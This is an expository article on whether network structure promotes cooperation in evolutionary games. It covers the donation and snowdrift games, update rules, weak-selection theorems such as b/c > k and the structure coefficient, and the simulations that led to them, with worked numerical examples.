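# Does network structure change cooperation in evolutionary games? Weak-selection theory and experiments with people

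## The game, the network and what it means for a strategy to be favoured

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members interact, earn payoffs, and pass on their behaviour at a rate that depends on those payoffs. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in the 1970s to explain conflict between animals. Economists, physicists and anthropologists have since applied it to people, among whom a behaviour spreads when others copy it. Much of the field is about cooperation, meaning behaviour that lowers an individual's own payoff and raises someone else's. Such behaviour is common, even though selection should eliminate it. One proposed explanation, called network reciprocity, is that individuals interact repeatedly with the same few neighbours rather than at random, so cooperators can cluster and benefit one another. Simulations and theorems have supported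 this hypothesis, under some conditions, since 1992, while most laboratory experiments with people have not. The disagreement is partly factual and partly due to using the phrase "promotes cooperation" for several different things.

### The donation game

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. In its simplest version, the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector does nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns:

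| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, because defecting avoids the cost of cooperating. But if both players defect, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, call a population well-mixed when every individual interacts with every other, or at least has the same chance of meeting any of them. Suppose such a population has 101 players, 51 of them cooperators, with b = 3 and c = 1. Each cooperator meets 50 cooperators among 100 partners and earns 3 × 0.50 − 1 = 0.50 on average. Each defector meets 51 cooperators and earns 3 × 0.51 = 1.53. By the payoff formulas in Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, this gap is c + b/(N − 1) in a population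 of N players, or 1.03 here. It doesn't depend on the number of cooperators, so defectors earn more whether cooperators are rare or common. If strategies with higher payoffs spread, cooperation disappears and the average payoff across all 101 players falls from about 1 to 0.

The donation game is one kind of prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner's dilemma requires only that defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff (T), followed by mutual cooperation (R), mutual defection (P) and cooperating with a defector (S), an order that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, write as T > R > P > S. Many simulations use a borderline case, the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who meets a defector gets zero whether they cooperate or defect. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026), a review, uses an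 example in which defecting against a cooperator gives 1.7, mutual cooperation gives 1 and every other outcome gives 0. In that example, defecting instead of cooperating gains a player 0.7 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, whereas in the donation game it gains c against both, so results for one game need not carry over to the other.

### Players on a graph

A network model places each player on a vertex of a graph and lets players interact only along its edges. A player's degree, k, is the number of neighbours they have, and a graph is regular if every player has the same degree. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) uses three kinds of regular graph that recur throughout this literature. On a ring, or cycle, each player is linked to the nearest players on either side, in the simplest case one on each side. A square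 lattice is a grid on which each player has four neighbours, or eight if diagonals count; theorists usually join opposite sides of the grid so that nobody sits at a border. A random regular graph links players at random, with the constraint that each has k links. A well-mixed population can also be represented as a regular graph, the complete graph, in which every player is linked to every other.

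In the donation game, a cooperator bears the cost c on each of its k links, so with i cooperating neighbours it earns bi − ck. A defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. Some models divide these totals by k and use the average. On a four-neighbour lattice with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 12 − 4 = 8, while a defector earns 6 next to two cooperators and 0 when surrounded by defectors. Some cooperators can therefore earn more than some defectors, which never happens when everyone meets everyone. But at the edge of a cluster of cooperators, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns only 2, while a defector with two earns 6. Whether the cluster grows or shrinks depends on whose payoffs count when a player changes strategy.

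### Rules for changing strategy

The update rule, by which a player keeps or changes strategy, is therefore as much a part of the model as the game and the graph. Classical game theory doesn't need one, because perfectly rational players work out the equilibrium at once. Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that when players are less than perfectly rational, the modeller has to specify what they remember, how they search and when they switch, and that there are many ways to do so. Four update rules matter most here.

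Under death-birth updating, a player is chosen at random, regardless of payoff, and removed from its place on the graph. The new player there copies the strategy of one of the neighbours, and a neighbour with a higher payoff is more likely to be the one copied.

Birth-death updating first draws one player from the whole population, and players with higher payoffs are more likely to be drawn. That player's strategy then replaces that of a randomly chosen neighbour.

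Under pairwise comparison, a randomly chosen player compares payoffs with one randomly chosen neighbour and copies that neighbour's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−wΔ)). Here Δ is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's, and w sets how strongly this difference affects the probability. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is 1/2.

Under aspiration updating, a randomly chosen player compares their own payoff with a target level and ignores other players' payoffs. The further the payoff falls below the target, the more likely the player is to switch to the other strategy, though even a satisfied player sometimes switches.

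The terms "birth" and "death" come from biology, but the rules can also describe learning. Nowak and colleagues interpret the death-birth rule as a person deciding to reconsider their strategy, then copying one of their neighbours' strategies with probability proportional to its success. In *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021) distinguish imitation rules, which use other people's payoffs, from self-evaluation rules such as aspiration updating, which do not. The first three rules above are imitation rules.

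### Weak selection

All four rules have a parameter, the selection intensity w, that sets how strongly payoffs matter. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak define the fitness of a player with payoff P as 1 − w + wP. At w = 1 fitness equals payoff, and at w = 0 the game has no influence. Suppose the cooperator with payoff 2 and the defector with payoff 6 at the edge of the cluster compete for a vacant place under death-birth updating. At w = 1 the defector wins it with probability 6/8, or 75%. At w = 0.01 the fitnesses are 1.01 and 1.05, and the defector's chance is 51%.

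Weak selection is the limit in which w approaches zero. Strategy changes are then nearly random, with a slight bias from payoffs. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify it by noting that any one game is only one of many influences on an individual's success. Zhou and colleagues add that people may be unsure about the payoffs or have no clear preference between the strategies. Weak selection also makes the mathematics tractable, because small effects simply add up. Theorems derived this way are exact in the limit but only suggestive for stronger selection. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* gives examples, from multiplayer games in well-mixed populations, in which the more common strategy under weak selection becomes the less common one as selection grows stronger.

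### Two tests of success

If players only ever copy one another, a strategy that disappears cannot come back, so a finite population must end up all cooperating or all defecting. The fixation probability of cooperation, ρ_C, is the chance that a single cooperator, put in a random position among N − 1 defectors, eventually turns the whole population to cooperation. If payoffs had no effect, each of the N players would be equally likely to be the one whose strategy takes over, so this chance would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperation by this test if ρ_C exceeds 1/N. In a population of 100 the threshold is 1%, so cooperation is favoured even if it takes over in only 1.1% of attempts.

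Fixation can also take a very long time. Wang and colleagues simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma on a 100 by 100 lattice with death-birth updating. At a selection intensity of 0.01, the population drifted almost at random and soon became uniform. At 0.1, it settled into a fluctuating mixture of cooperators and defectors, where the share of cooperators is more informative than the fixation probability.

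Aspiration updating requires a second test of whether selection favours a strategy. Dissatisfied players can abandon a strategy that everyone around them uses, so the population never settles. The same is true under imitation rules if players occasionally pick a strategy at random, which biologists call mutation. For these models, theorists calculate a strategy's abundance, which is the average share of players using it over the long run. Selection favours the strategy if its abundance is above one half, the share expected by chance alone.

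Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, note that when mutation is very rare, an abundance above one half for strategy A is equivalent to ρ_A > ρ_B, meaning that A takes over from B more readily than B from A. This condition differs from ρ_A > 1/N because, in a game where each strategy does best when rare, both strategies can beat the neutral benchmark of 1/N. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) identifies the games in which the two conditions cannot conflict under weak selection, which are those where switching strategy gains or loses the same amount whatever the partner does. The donation game is one of them, but the weak prisoner's dilemma is not.

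### One number for the network

Let A and B be any two strategies, and let a, b, c and d be what A earns against A, A against B, B against A, and B against B. (In formulas with all four letters, b and c are these entries of the payoff matrix; elsewhere they mean benefit and cost.) Tarnita and colleagues proved that under weak selection A is more abundant than B exactly when

σa + b > c + σd.

The structure coefficient σ can depend on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs.

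The proof starts with the case of no selection, where A and B differ only in name, so each has an abundance of exactly one half. Weak selection shifts this by a small amount, which is a weighted sum of the four payoffs. Swapping the names of the strategies must turn the condition for A into the condition for B, so a and d must have weights of equal size, as must b and c. The only remaining parameter is the ratio of these two sizes, σ. The proof assumes that switching probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs near zero selection intensity, and that the update rule treats the strategies differently only because of their payoffs. It also assumes that if the only payoff in the game is a gain to A from meeting B, that gain does not disfavour A, which fixes the direction of the inequality.

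σ is the weight of meetings between players of the same strategy relative to meetings between players of different strategies. If σ = 1, the condition reduces to a + b > c + d, and the favoured strategy is the one that earns more against a partner equally likely to play either. A σ above 1 reflects clustering of players with the same strategy. In a well-mixed population under death-birth or birth-death updating, σ is (N − 2)/N, slightly below 1, because players cannot meet themselves and so meet others with their own strategy a little less often. For the donation game with benefit 3 and cost 1, the condition becomes 2σ − 1 > 3, so selection favours cooperation only if σ is above 2.

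According to *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020), σ captures everything relevant about population structure only under weak selection and only for the mean frequency of a strategy. If two networks have the same σ, a strategy's mean frequency falls on the same side of one half in both, but its distance from one half may differ.

### Three questions

People often confuse three questions: which strategy selection favours, what share of players cooperate, and whether it matters if players keep their neighbours or get new ones every round. A small calculation shows how the first two differ.

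Take two random regular graphs of 1,001 players each, one with degree 4 and the other with degree 8, and let everyone play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 under death-birth updating. On large regular graphs under weak selection, Ohtsuki and colleagues found, this rule favours cooperation only if b/c > k. The ratio here is 3, so defection is the favoured strategy on both graphs. To see by how much, one can put the donation game into their general formula for the ratio of fixation probabilities, which then becomes

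ρ_C/ρ_D = 1 + w(N − 1)(b − kc).

If w = 0.00002, then w(N − 1) = 0.02, and the ratio ρ_C/ρ_D is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 with four neighbours and 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 with eight. Defection is therefore favoured on both graphs. If very rare mutations keep restarting the contest, the long-run share of cooperators, ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D), is 49.5% with four neighbours but 47.4% with eight.

The difference is small because selection is weak. Some of it arises because players with eight neighbours add up twice as many payoffs, but averaging the payoffs instead would only reduce the difference, not eliminate it. Similarly, higher stakes under weak selection push the share of cooperators further from one half but do not change which strategy is favoured. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) notes that, for pairwise comparison in a well-mixed population, multiplying every payoff by some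 factor has the same effect as multiplying the selection intensity by that factor.

The third question requires a comparison that keeps degree and payoffs the same and changes only whether players keep their neighbours. Experimenters use a shuffled control, in which players get new neighbours every round so that no lasting clusters can form. Shuffling removes assortment, which is the share of cooperators among cooperators' neighbours minus the share of cooperators among defectors' neighbours. In the four-neighbour example, selection would still favour defection after shuffling, but cooperators would lose the help they get from one another, and their share would drop further below one half. An experimenter could therefore find a real network effect by comparing fixed with shuffled neighbours, even though selection favours defection in both conditions.

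Theorists have mostly answered the first question, which strategy is favoured. A 2015 result, for instance, shows that under aspiration updating every regular graph favours the same strategy, but not how much cooperation each graph has. Experimenters measure shares of cooperators, usually over a few dozen rounds, and compare them between conditions. Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed a laboratory test of their theory that also concerns levels of cooperation. They predicted that people playing on a given network should cooperate more if they have fewer neighbours. This prediction holds for people only if they change their strategies roughly as the model assumes.

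## 1992 to 2005: simulations in which the network decided the outcome

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published simulations in which cooperators survived among defectors, although players could not remember past encounters or punish anyone. The players occupied a square lattice and played the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which a player earns 1 for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator and 0 otherwise. In a well-mixed population, cooperators die out when T exceeds 1, but on the lattice they can survive even at T = 1.65. The paper became the standard example of network reciprocity.

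### Copying the best-paid neighbour

In Nowak and May's model, everyone plays all their neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Then all players simultaneously adopt the strategy of whoever earned the most among their neighbours and themselves. Selection is as strong as it can be, because chance plays no part after the starting pattern is set and a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 5.

Szabó and Fáth show what happens along a straight front between cooperators and defectors when each player has eight neighbours. Suppose T = 1.5. A cooperator on the front has two cooperators beside it and three behind it, so it earns 5. A defector on the front touches three cooperators and earns 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, while the defectors behind it earn nothing. The best-paid player next to each front defector is thus a cooperator, and the whole row of defectors switches at once. The front advances by one row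 per round as long as 5 is more than 3T, which means T below 5/3. (Nowak and May also let players play against themselves. This gives each cooperator one more point and raises the threshold to 2.)

At T = 1.7 the front defectors earn 5.1 and no longer switch. The front cooperators don't switch either, because the cooperators behind them earn 8. The front stands still until 3T exceeds 8, so a solid block of cooperators can survive at values of T too high for it to grow.

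Defectors also reduce their own payoffs when they spread. At T = 1.1, a single defector among cooperators earns 8.8, and its eight neighbours, who earn 7 each, all copy it. In the resulting block of nine defectors, those at the corners earn 5.5 and those between the corners earn 3.3. Each of these eight now has a cooperating neighbour who earned 6 or 7, so all eight switch back to cooperating, and the cycle starts again.

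In 1993 Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance changed the model only by updating players one at a time, in random order, instead of all at once. Cooperation disappeared for the value of T they tried. Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied a year later that spatial structure still helped cooperation in a variety of other settings. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008), Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez compared both kinds of timing across a wide range of games. When players copied the best-paid neighbour, timing made an important difference only in a small region of games, which included Huberman and Glance's. When players copied a random neighbour with a probability proportional to how much more that neighbour earned, timing made almost no difference.

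Replacing the copying rule with the proportional rule had a much larger effect. A straight front favours cooperators only because everyone on it switches at the same time. Under the proportional rule at T = 1.5, a front defector who looks at a front cooperator switches with a probability of only about 4%, because the cooperator leads by just 0.5 points. Some defectors switch and others don't, so the front becomes ragged. A defector left between two new cooperators has five cooperating neighbours and earns 7.5, while no cooperator next to it can earn more than 7, so defection spreads from that spot.

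### Sharing the work in a snowdrift

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure could also reduce cooperation. They studied the snowdrift game, in which two people are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift blocking a road. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. In their version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 − r and the defector gets 1 + r. The number r, between 0 and 1, rises with the effort of shovelling relative to its benefit.

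In the snowdrift game, the best choice is the opposite of the partner's, so both strategies persist in a well-mixed population, and the share of cooperators settles at 1 − r. Hauert and Doebeli used the proportional copying rule on a lattice with eight neighbours and found that the lattice raised this share only when r was below about 0.15. Above that, there were fewer cooperators than in a well-mixed population, and at high r they died out. This is surprising because the game favours cooperators more than the prisoner's dilemma does.

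Roca and colleagues explain the loss by the difference between local and overall shares of cooperators. When r = 0.6, the well-mixed share is 40%. If 40% of a player's neighbours cooperate, a cooperator's average payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and a defector's is 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. But copying makes neighbours alike, so players near cooperators have a higher share of cooperating neighbours than the overall share. Where half the neighbours cooperate, a defector averages 0.80 and a cooperator 0.70. Defection therefore spreads until the local share falls to 40%, when the overall share is below 40%.

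In the interactive simulations on Hauert's website, EvoLudo, cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma form compact clusters that protect most of them from defectors. In the snowdrift game, cooperators branch out into defectors' territory. Defectors then invade along the uneven edges and reduce the cooperators to thin filaments.

The finding seemed to contradict a 1996 paper by Timothy Killingback and Doebeli, which found that a lattice increased cooperation in an equivalent game. Hauert and Doebeli attributed their result to the payoffs of the snowdrift game. In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues point out that this cannot be the whole explanation, because the payoffs change smoothly from the prisoner's dilemma to the snowdrift game, and Nowak and May had worked almost exactly at the boundary between them. The papers also used different update rules. Killingback and Doebeli, like Nowak and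 May, had players copy the best-paid neighbour. With that rule, the lattice increases cooperation in the snowdrift game up to r of about 0.7, instead of 0.15.

### Players with many neighbours

On a lattice, every player has the same number of neighbours. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the same two games on scale-free networks, in which most players have few neighbours and a few, the hubs, have very many. Cooperators did far better there than on regular graphs, and came to dominate the population at values of T where they would otherwise have been rare or extinct.

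The mechanism depends on players adding up their payoffs over all their neighbours. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, a hub with 50 neighbours, 20 of them cooperators, earns 30 if it defects and 20 if it cooperates. An ordinary player with four neighbours can earn at most 6, so the hub's neighbours tend to copy it in either case. If the hub defects, its neighbours become defectors, and once only five cooperators are left it earns 7.5. If it cooperates, its neighbours become cooperators, and with 45 of them it earns 45. A defecting hub whose neighbours have copied it is then likely to copy a cooperating hub it is linked to. Cooperating hubs are hard to displace, and they keep their neighbours cooperating.

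Roca and colleagues found that this advantage was robust mainly in the snowdrift game, where a cooperator gains something even from a defector, so every extra neighbour raises its payoff. In the donation game, a cooperator loses c on every link and gains b from each neighbour who cooperates. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, of whom 10 cooperate, earns 30 − 50 = −20, and nobody has reason to copy it. The weak prisoner's dilemma lies between these cases, since a cooperator neither gains nor loses by meeting a defector. Across prisoner's dilemmas, unequal degrees raised cooperation less, and the effect depended heavily on the update rule. When players copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, cooperation peaked on networks with moderate differences in degree rather than on scale-free ones. Experiments with people on networks with hubs, and exact results for irregular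 graphs, came only later.

### The same games under other rules

By this time researchers had varied the game, the network and the update rule, but often all at once, so it was hard to tell which one caused an effect. Roca and colleagues set out to separate them. They fixed the payoffs for mutual cooperation at 1 and mutual defection at 0, then varied T from 0 to 2 and the payoff for cooperating with a defector (S) from −1 to 1. This gave 1,681 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the partner's choice, and mutual cooperation pays most. For each game they ran 100 simulations of 10,000 players over 10,000 rounds, usually starting with half the players as cooperators.

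They compared each lattice with a well-mixed population and also with random regular graphs of the same degree. The second comparison separates the effect of spatial arrangement from that of merely having few, fixed neighbours. On lattices with eight neighbours, cooperation changed as follows relative to a well-mixed population:

| Game | Proportional copying | Copying the best-paid neighbour |
|---|---|---|
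| Prisoner's dilemma | Almost no change | More cooperation in part of the range |
| Snowdrift | Less, except at low T | More over most of the range |
| Stag hunt | More | More |

Network structure consistently increased cooperation only in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, copying the neighbour with the highest payoff was the only imitation rule tested that increased cooperation substantially. Most of that increase required clustering, where a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. On the lattice with four neighbours per player, a player's neighbours are never neighbours of each other, and the results closely resembled those on a random regular graph of degree 4. With eight neighbours per player, two randomly chosen neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other with probability 3/7. A defector that switches to cooperation at the edge of a group of cooperators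 then usually has several neighbours in the group, not just the one it copied.

Roca and colleagues also tested best response, a rule under which players sometimes switch to whatever would have earned the most against their neighbours' current choices, instead of copying anyone. Networks then made almost no difference, except that lattices shifted the outcome of some stag hunts. The effect of networks therefore depended on whether players imitated at all, as well as on how precisely they did so.

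They also ran pairwise comparison at several selection intensities w. At w = 10 the results resembled those for proportional copying. As they lowered w to 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the network's influence shrank, both on lattices with eight neighbours and on scale-free networks. The front from Nowak and May's model illustrates why. At T = 1.5 the front cooperator earns 5 and the front defector 4.5. At w = 10, when one of them considers copying the other, the defector switches with a probability of 99% and the cooperator with 1%. At w = 0.1 the probabilities are 51% and 49%. A cluster of cooperators still earns more than its surroundings, but its edges move back and forth almost at random, so its higher payoff has little effect on whether it grows.

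Stronger selection does not always help. Szabó and Fáth describe simulations of the weak prisoner's dilemma on a lattice with four neighbours, in which players updated one at a time by pairwise comparison. At T = 1.03, cooperators survived only when w was between about 0.9 and 12. At w = 2.5, they died out once T exceeded 1.07, far below the 5/3 at which the front stops advancing in Nowak and May's model. Adding some randomness to copying the best can also help. In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), players sometimes copied the best-paid neighbour and sometimes used a stochastic imitation rule, and the mixture could produce more cooperation than either rule alone.

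All these simulations measured how many players cooperated, so they left open whether a network could change which strategy weak selection favours.

### Beliefs in 2005 and the need for theorems

In 2005 most of these systematic comparisons did not yet exist. According to *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009), researchers generally believed that almost any population structure helped cooperation in games where defection was otherwise the norm. The snowdrift result was a known exception, but they considered it peculiar to that game. In *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002), Hauert had already surveyed many games on lattices and concluded that space often promoted cooperation, including in the prisoner's dilemma for a small but important range of payoffs. He also considered the results almost independent of the update rule. Roca and colleagues later rejected that conclusion, partly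 because Hauert had stopped his simulations after 48 rounds, although populations of that size needed well over 1,000 rounds to settle.

A disagreement of this kind is hard to resolve with more simulations, because each run covers one game, one network, one rule and one starting pattern. A formula could show how the outcome depends on benefit, cost and degree together, and a proof would not depend on how long a simulation ran. But strong selection makes formulas hard to find. In Nowak and May's model, a player's next move depends on the strategies in a block of five by five players, which can form more than 33 million patterns, and a single misplaced defector can reverse the direction of a front. Under weak selection, the patterns are nearly those that random copying would produce, and mathematicians could already calculate how often neighbours share a strategy in that case. From 2006, theorists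 used weak selection to derive exact results, which therefore applied to the conditions in which simulations had shown networks to have the least effect on the level of cooperation.

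## 2006 to 2013: imitation on regular graphs under weak selection

In 2006 Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation to derive the b/c > k rule for death-birth updating on large regular graphs under weak selection. In 2013 Yu-Ting Chen published a proof for every regular graph. The exact results confirmed the rule but also showed that it is narrow. The shape of the graph hardly affects it, and under two common imitation rules selection does not favour cooperation at any benefit-to-cost ratio.

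### A ring of players

The reasoning is easiest to follow on a ring where everyone has one neighbour on each side. The copies of a single cooperator always form one unbroken block, so only the two ends of the block matter. At each end of a long block, a cooperator stands next to a defector. Under death-birth updating, the boundary between them moves only if one of these two dies.

If the defector at the boundary dies, its two neighbours compete to fill the empty place. The boundary cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and earns b − 2c, while the defector further back earns nothing. If the boundary cooperator dies instead, the competitors are a cooperator from inside the block, who earns 2b − 2c, and the boundary defector, who earns b. In both cases, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is b − 2c, so the block tends to grow if b/c is above 2 and to shrink if it is below 2.

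With b = 3 and c = 1, the defector at the boundary earns 3 and the cooperator facing it earns only 1. The block can still grow because these two never compete with each other. Each can take the other's place only after the other has died, and it then competes for that place with a different player.

### From pairs of neighbours to b/c > k

With more neighbours, a group of cooperators can break into pieces of too many shapes to analyse one by one. Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, which tracks only x, the share of cooperators in the population, and q(C|C), the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. The probability that a defector's neighbour cooperates, q(C|D), follows from these two, because the number of links between cooperators and defectors is the same whether counted from the cooperators' side or the defectors'. The method ignores all larger patterns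 and treats the neighbours' strategies as independent of one another once a player's own strategy is known.

The derivation begins with clustering, and for this step one can leave payoffs out, so that a vacant place goes to a copy of a random neighbour. Suppose a defector dies and a copy of a cooperator takes its place. The newcomer has at least one cooperating neighbour, namely the one it copied. Its other k − 1 neighbours were a defector's neighbours until a moment ago, so each cooperates with probability q(C|D). The number of links between two cooperators has risen by 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) on average. Now suppose a cooperator dies and a copy of a defector replaces it. One neighbour of the vacant place was certainly a defector, and the other k − 1 each cooperated with probability q(C|C), so (k − 1)q(C|C) links between cooperators disappear. When payoffs play no part, both events are equally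 common. Clustering stops changing once the gains equal the losses, which means

q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1).

The left side is the assortment. It is 1/3 with four neighbours and 1/7 with eight, whatever the share of cooperators. Solving for q(C|C) gives

q(C|C) = [(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1).

On a graph where each player has four neighbours, if half of the players cooperate, two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one third of a defector's. If only 10% cooperate, the figures are 40% and about 7%.

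Under weak selection, clusters form much faster than the overall share of cooperators, x, changes. Copying creates clusters even when payoffs don't matter, but apart from chance fluctuations, which are small in a large population, x changes only through the slight bias from payoffs. Suppose that half the players on a large graph of degree 4 cooperate, scattered at random, and that b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.001. According to the equations of Ohtsuki and colleagues, q(C|C) initially rises from 0.5 at 0.25 per round, where a round gives each player one update on average, and gets close to its final value of 0.67 within a few rounds. Payoffs change x by less than 0.001 per round. It falls slightly while the cooperators are still scattered, then rises by less than 0.0002 per round once clusters have formed. Clustering therefore has time to settle again after every small change in x, so one can use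 the formula for q(C|C) as though it always held.

Payoffs come back in when a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place. Both received the same from the player who died, so only their other k − 1 neighbours make a difference. Among these, the cooperator has (k − 1)[q(C|C) − q(C|D)] more cooperators than the defector, and by the result above this number is exactly 1. The cooperator therefore receives one extra benefit b, but pays the cost c on all k links. It leads by

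b − kc.

This explains why extra neighbours make it harder for cooperation to evolve. Clustering gives a cooperator one additional cooperating neighbour whatever the degree, but the payoff a cooperator gives up grows with every link.

The lead doesn't depend on x, so selection pushes in the same direction from the first cooperator to the last. To get from this push to a fixation probability, Ohtsuki and colleagues treated x as a quantity that wanders at random with a slight drift, and calculated how likely it is to reach 1 before it reaches 0. For a single cooperator in a large population, the probability is approximately

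ρ_C = 1/N + (w/2)(b − kc),

which is above 1/N exactly when b/c > k.

They checked the rule with populations of 100 and 500 players at w = 0.01, running a million simulations for each combination of graph, degree and benefit. The graphs included rings, lattices and random regular graphs, with up to ten neighbours per player. Selection never favoured cooperation when b/c was below k, and often favoured it only when b/c was somewhat higher than k, especially in the smaller population and with many neighbours.

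### Small populations

The approximation requires weak selection, the same degree for everyone and a population much larger than k. The graph must also have no triangles or other short loops, because these make a player's neighbours resemble one another in ways that tracking only pairs of players misses. The approximation is exact only on an infinite tree, in which every player has k links and no path returns to its start except by turning back. A large random regular graph is locally similar to such a tree, but a lattice is not, because a square lattice is full of loops of four players and the version with eight neighbours is full of triangles.

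In 2007 Taylor, Day and Wild, in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, dispensed with the assumptions about size and loops. They used inclusive fitness, a method that the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. It adds up the effects of one act on everybody in the population, weighting each person by their relatedness to the actor. On a graph, relatedness measures how much more likely two players are than average to have inherited their strategies from the same ancestor. For death-birth updating, the sum is positive when

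b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2),

and for a population with more than 2k players this gives the threshold

b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

With 100 players and four neighbours each, the ratio must exceed 4 × 98/92, or about 4.26. With 16 players, it must exceed 4 × 14/8, or 7. The formula also accounts for the gaps in the earlier simulations. For ten neighbours, the threshold is 12.25 in a population of 100 and about 10.4 in a population of 500.

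Taylor and colleagues proved this for graphs with a strong symmetry they call bi-transitivity, which means that for any two positions, some rearrangement of the players swaps them and leaves the graph unchanged. Rings and square lattices have this symmetry, but a typical random regular graph does not.

Tarnita and colleagues contributed the step from the donation game to other games. Inserting the donation game into their condition σa + b > c + σd shows that the critical ratio of benefit to cost is (σ + 1)/(σ − 1). One can therefore work out σ from the critical ratio, and then apply it to any game between two strategies. For the threshold of Taylor and colleagues this yields

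σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N],

which approaches (k + 1)/(k − 1) as the population grows. For four neighbours the values are:

| Players (N) | σ | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.66 | 4.02 |
| 100 | 1.61 | 4.26 |
| 16 | 1.33 | 7 |
| 9 | 1.07 | 28 |
| 8 | 1 | No ratio is enough |
| 6 | 0.78 | No ratio is enough |

The last two rows have N at or below 2k. In the condition b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2), the N/k term arises because clustering directs a cooperator's gifts towards other cooperators. But cooperators cannot give to themselves, so in a small population defectors receive more than their share, which accounts for the −2 on the left. At N = 2k the two effects cancel, so gifts of any size do nothing to help cooperation spread, but cooperators still bear the cost.

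When N is below 2k, cooperation helps defectors more than cooperators, and the formula gives a negative threshold. With six players and four neighbours each, the threshold is −8. Selection then favours players who give up 1 unit of payoff per neighbour to reduce that neighbour's payoff by more than 8, because the damage falls mostly on their competitors. Biologists call this behaviour spite. On a complete graph, where k = N − 1, the threshold is −(N − 1), which *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also notes. The formula therefore includes the classical result that a well-mixed population never favours cooperation.

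The proof for all regular graphs came from Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, who called the original derivation clever but not rigorous. He started from the voter model, in which players copy random neighbours regardless of payoffs, and treated the game as a small disturbance of it. His method traces strategies backwards, from each player to the neighbour they copied and so on, until two such lines meet; researchers later used these meeting times for networks on which degrees differ. For a single cooperator in a random position, his result is

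ρ_C = 1/N + (w/2N)[b(N − 2k) − ck(N − 2)],

plus terms of order w² that vanish in the limit. In a population of 100 with four neighbours each, c = 1 and w = 0.001, cooperation takes over with probability 1.034% if b = 5. If b = 4.1 the probability is 0.993%, just under the neutral 1%, although the ratio is above k.

Chen also showed that the threshold is the same for any initial number of cooperators, provided their positions are random. If n of the N players start as cooperators, selection raises their chance of taking over above n/N under the same condition as for a single cooperator.

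All these thresholds assume that mutations are rare. Tarnita and colleagues simulated a ring of five players in which one copy in five picked a strategy at random, and measured σ = 1.27 instead of the formula's 1.4. This raises the threshold for b/c from 6 to more than 8.

### Same size and degree, same threshold

Chen's formula depends only on the population size and the degree. Triangles are common on a ring where each player has two neighbours on either side and absent from a square lattice, while a random regular graph of degree 4 has no regular pattern. With 100 players on each, all three graphs have a threshold of 4.26, and a randomly placed cooperator takes over with the same probability, to first order in the effect of payoffs. If mutations are rare, the long-run share of cooperators is therefore almost the same too.

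This is unexpected given the simulations of Roca and colleagues, in which most of the benefit of a network required triangles. But the players in those simulations copied their best-paid neighbour. Under weak selection, small effects add together, so only a player's average number of cooperating neighbours matters.

Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, show why the arrangement of links does not matter in the donation game. Their derivation uses the probability that a random walk, which moves at each step from a player to one of that player's neighbours, returns to its starting point after two steps. On a regular graph where each player has k neighbours, this probability is 1/k however the links are arranged, because the walk must go back along the link it has just used. Triangles allow a walk to return in three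 steps, but the calculation for this game does not involve such returns.

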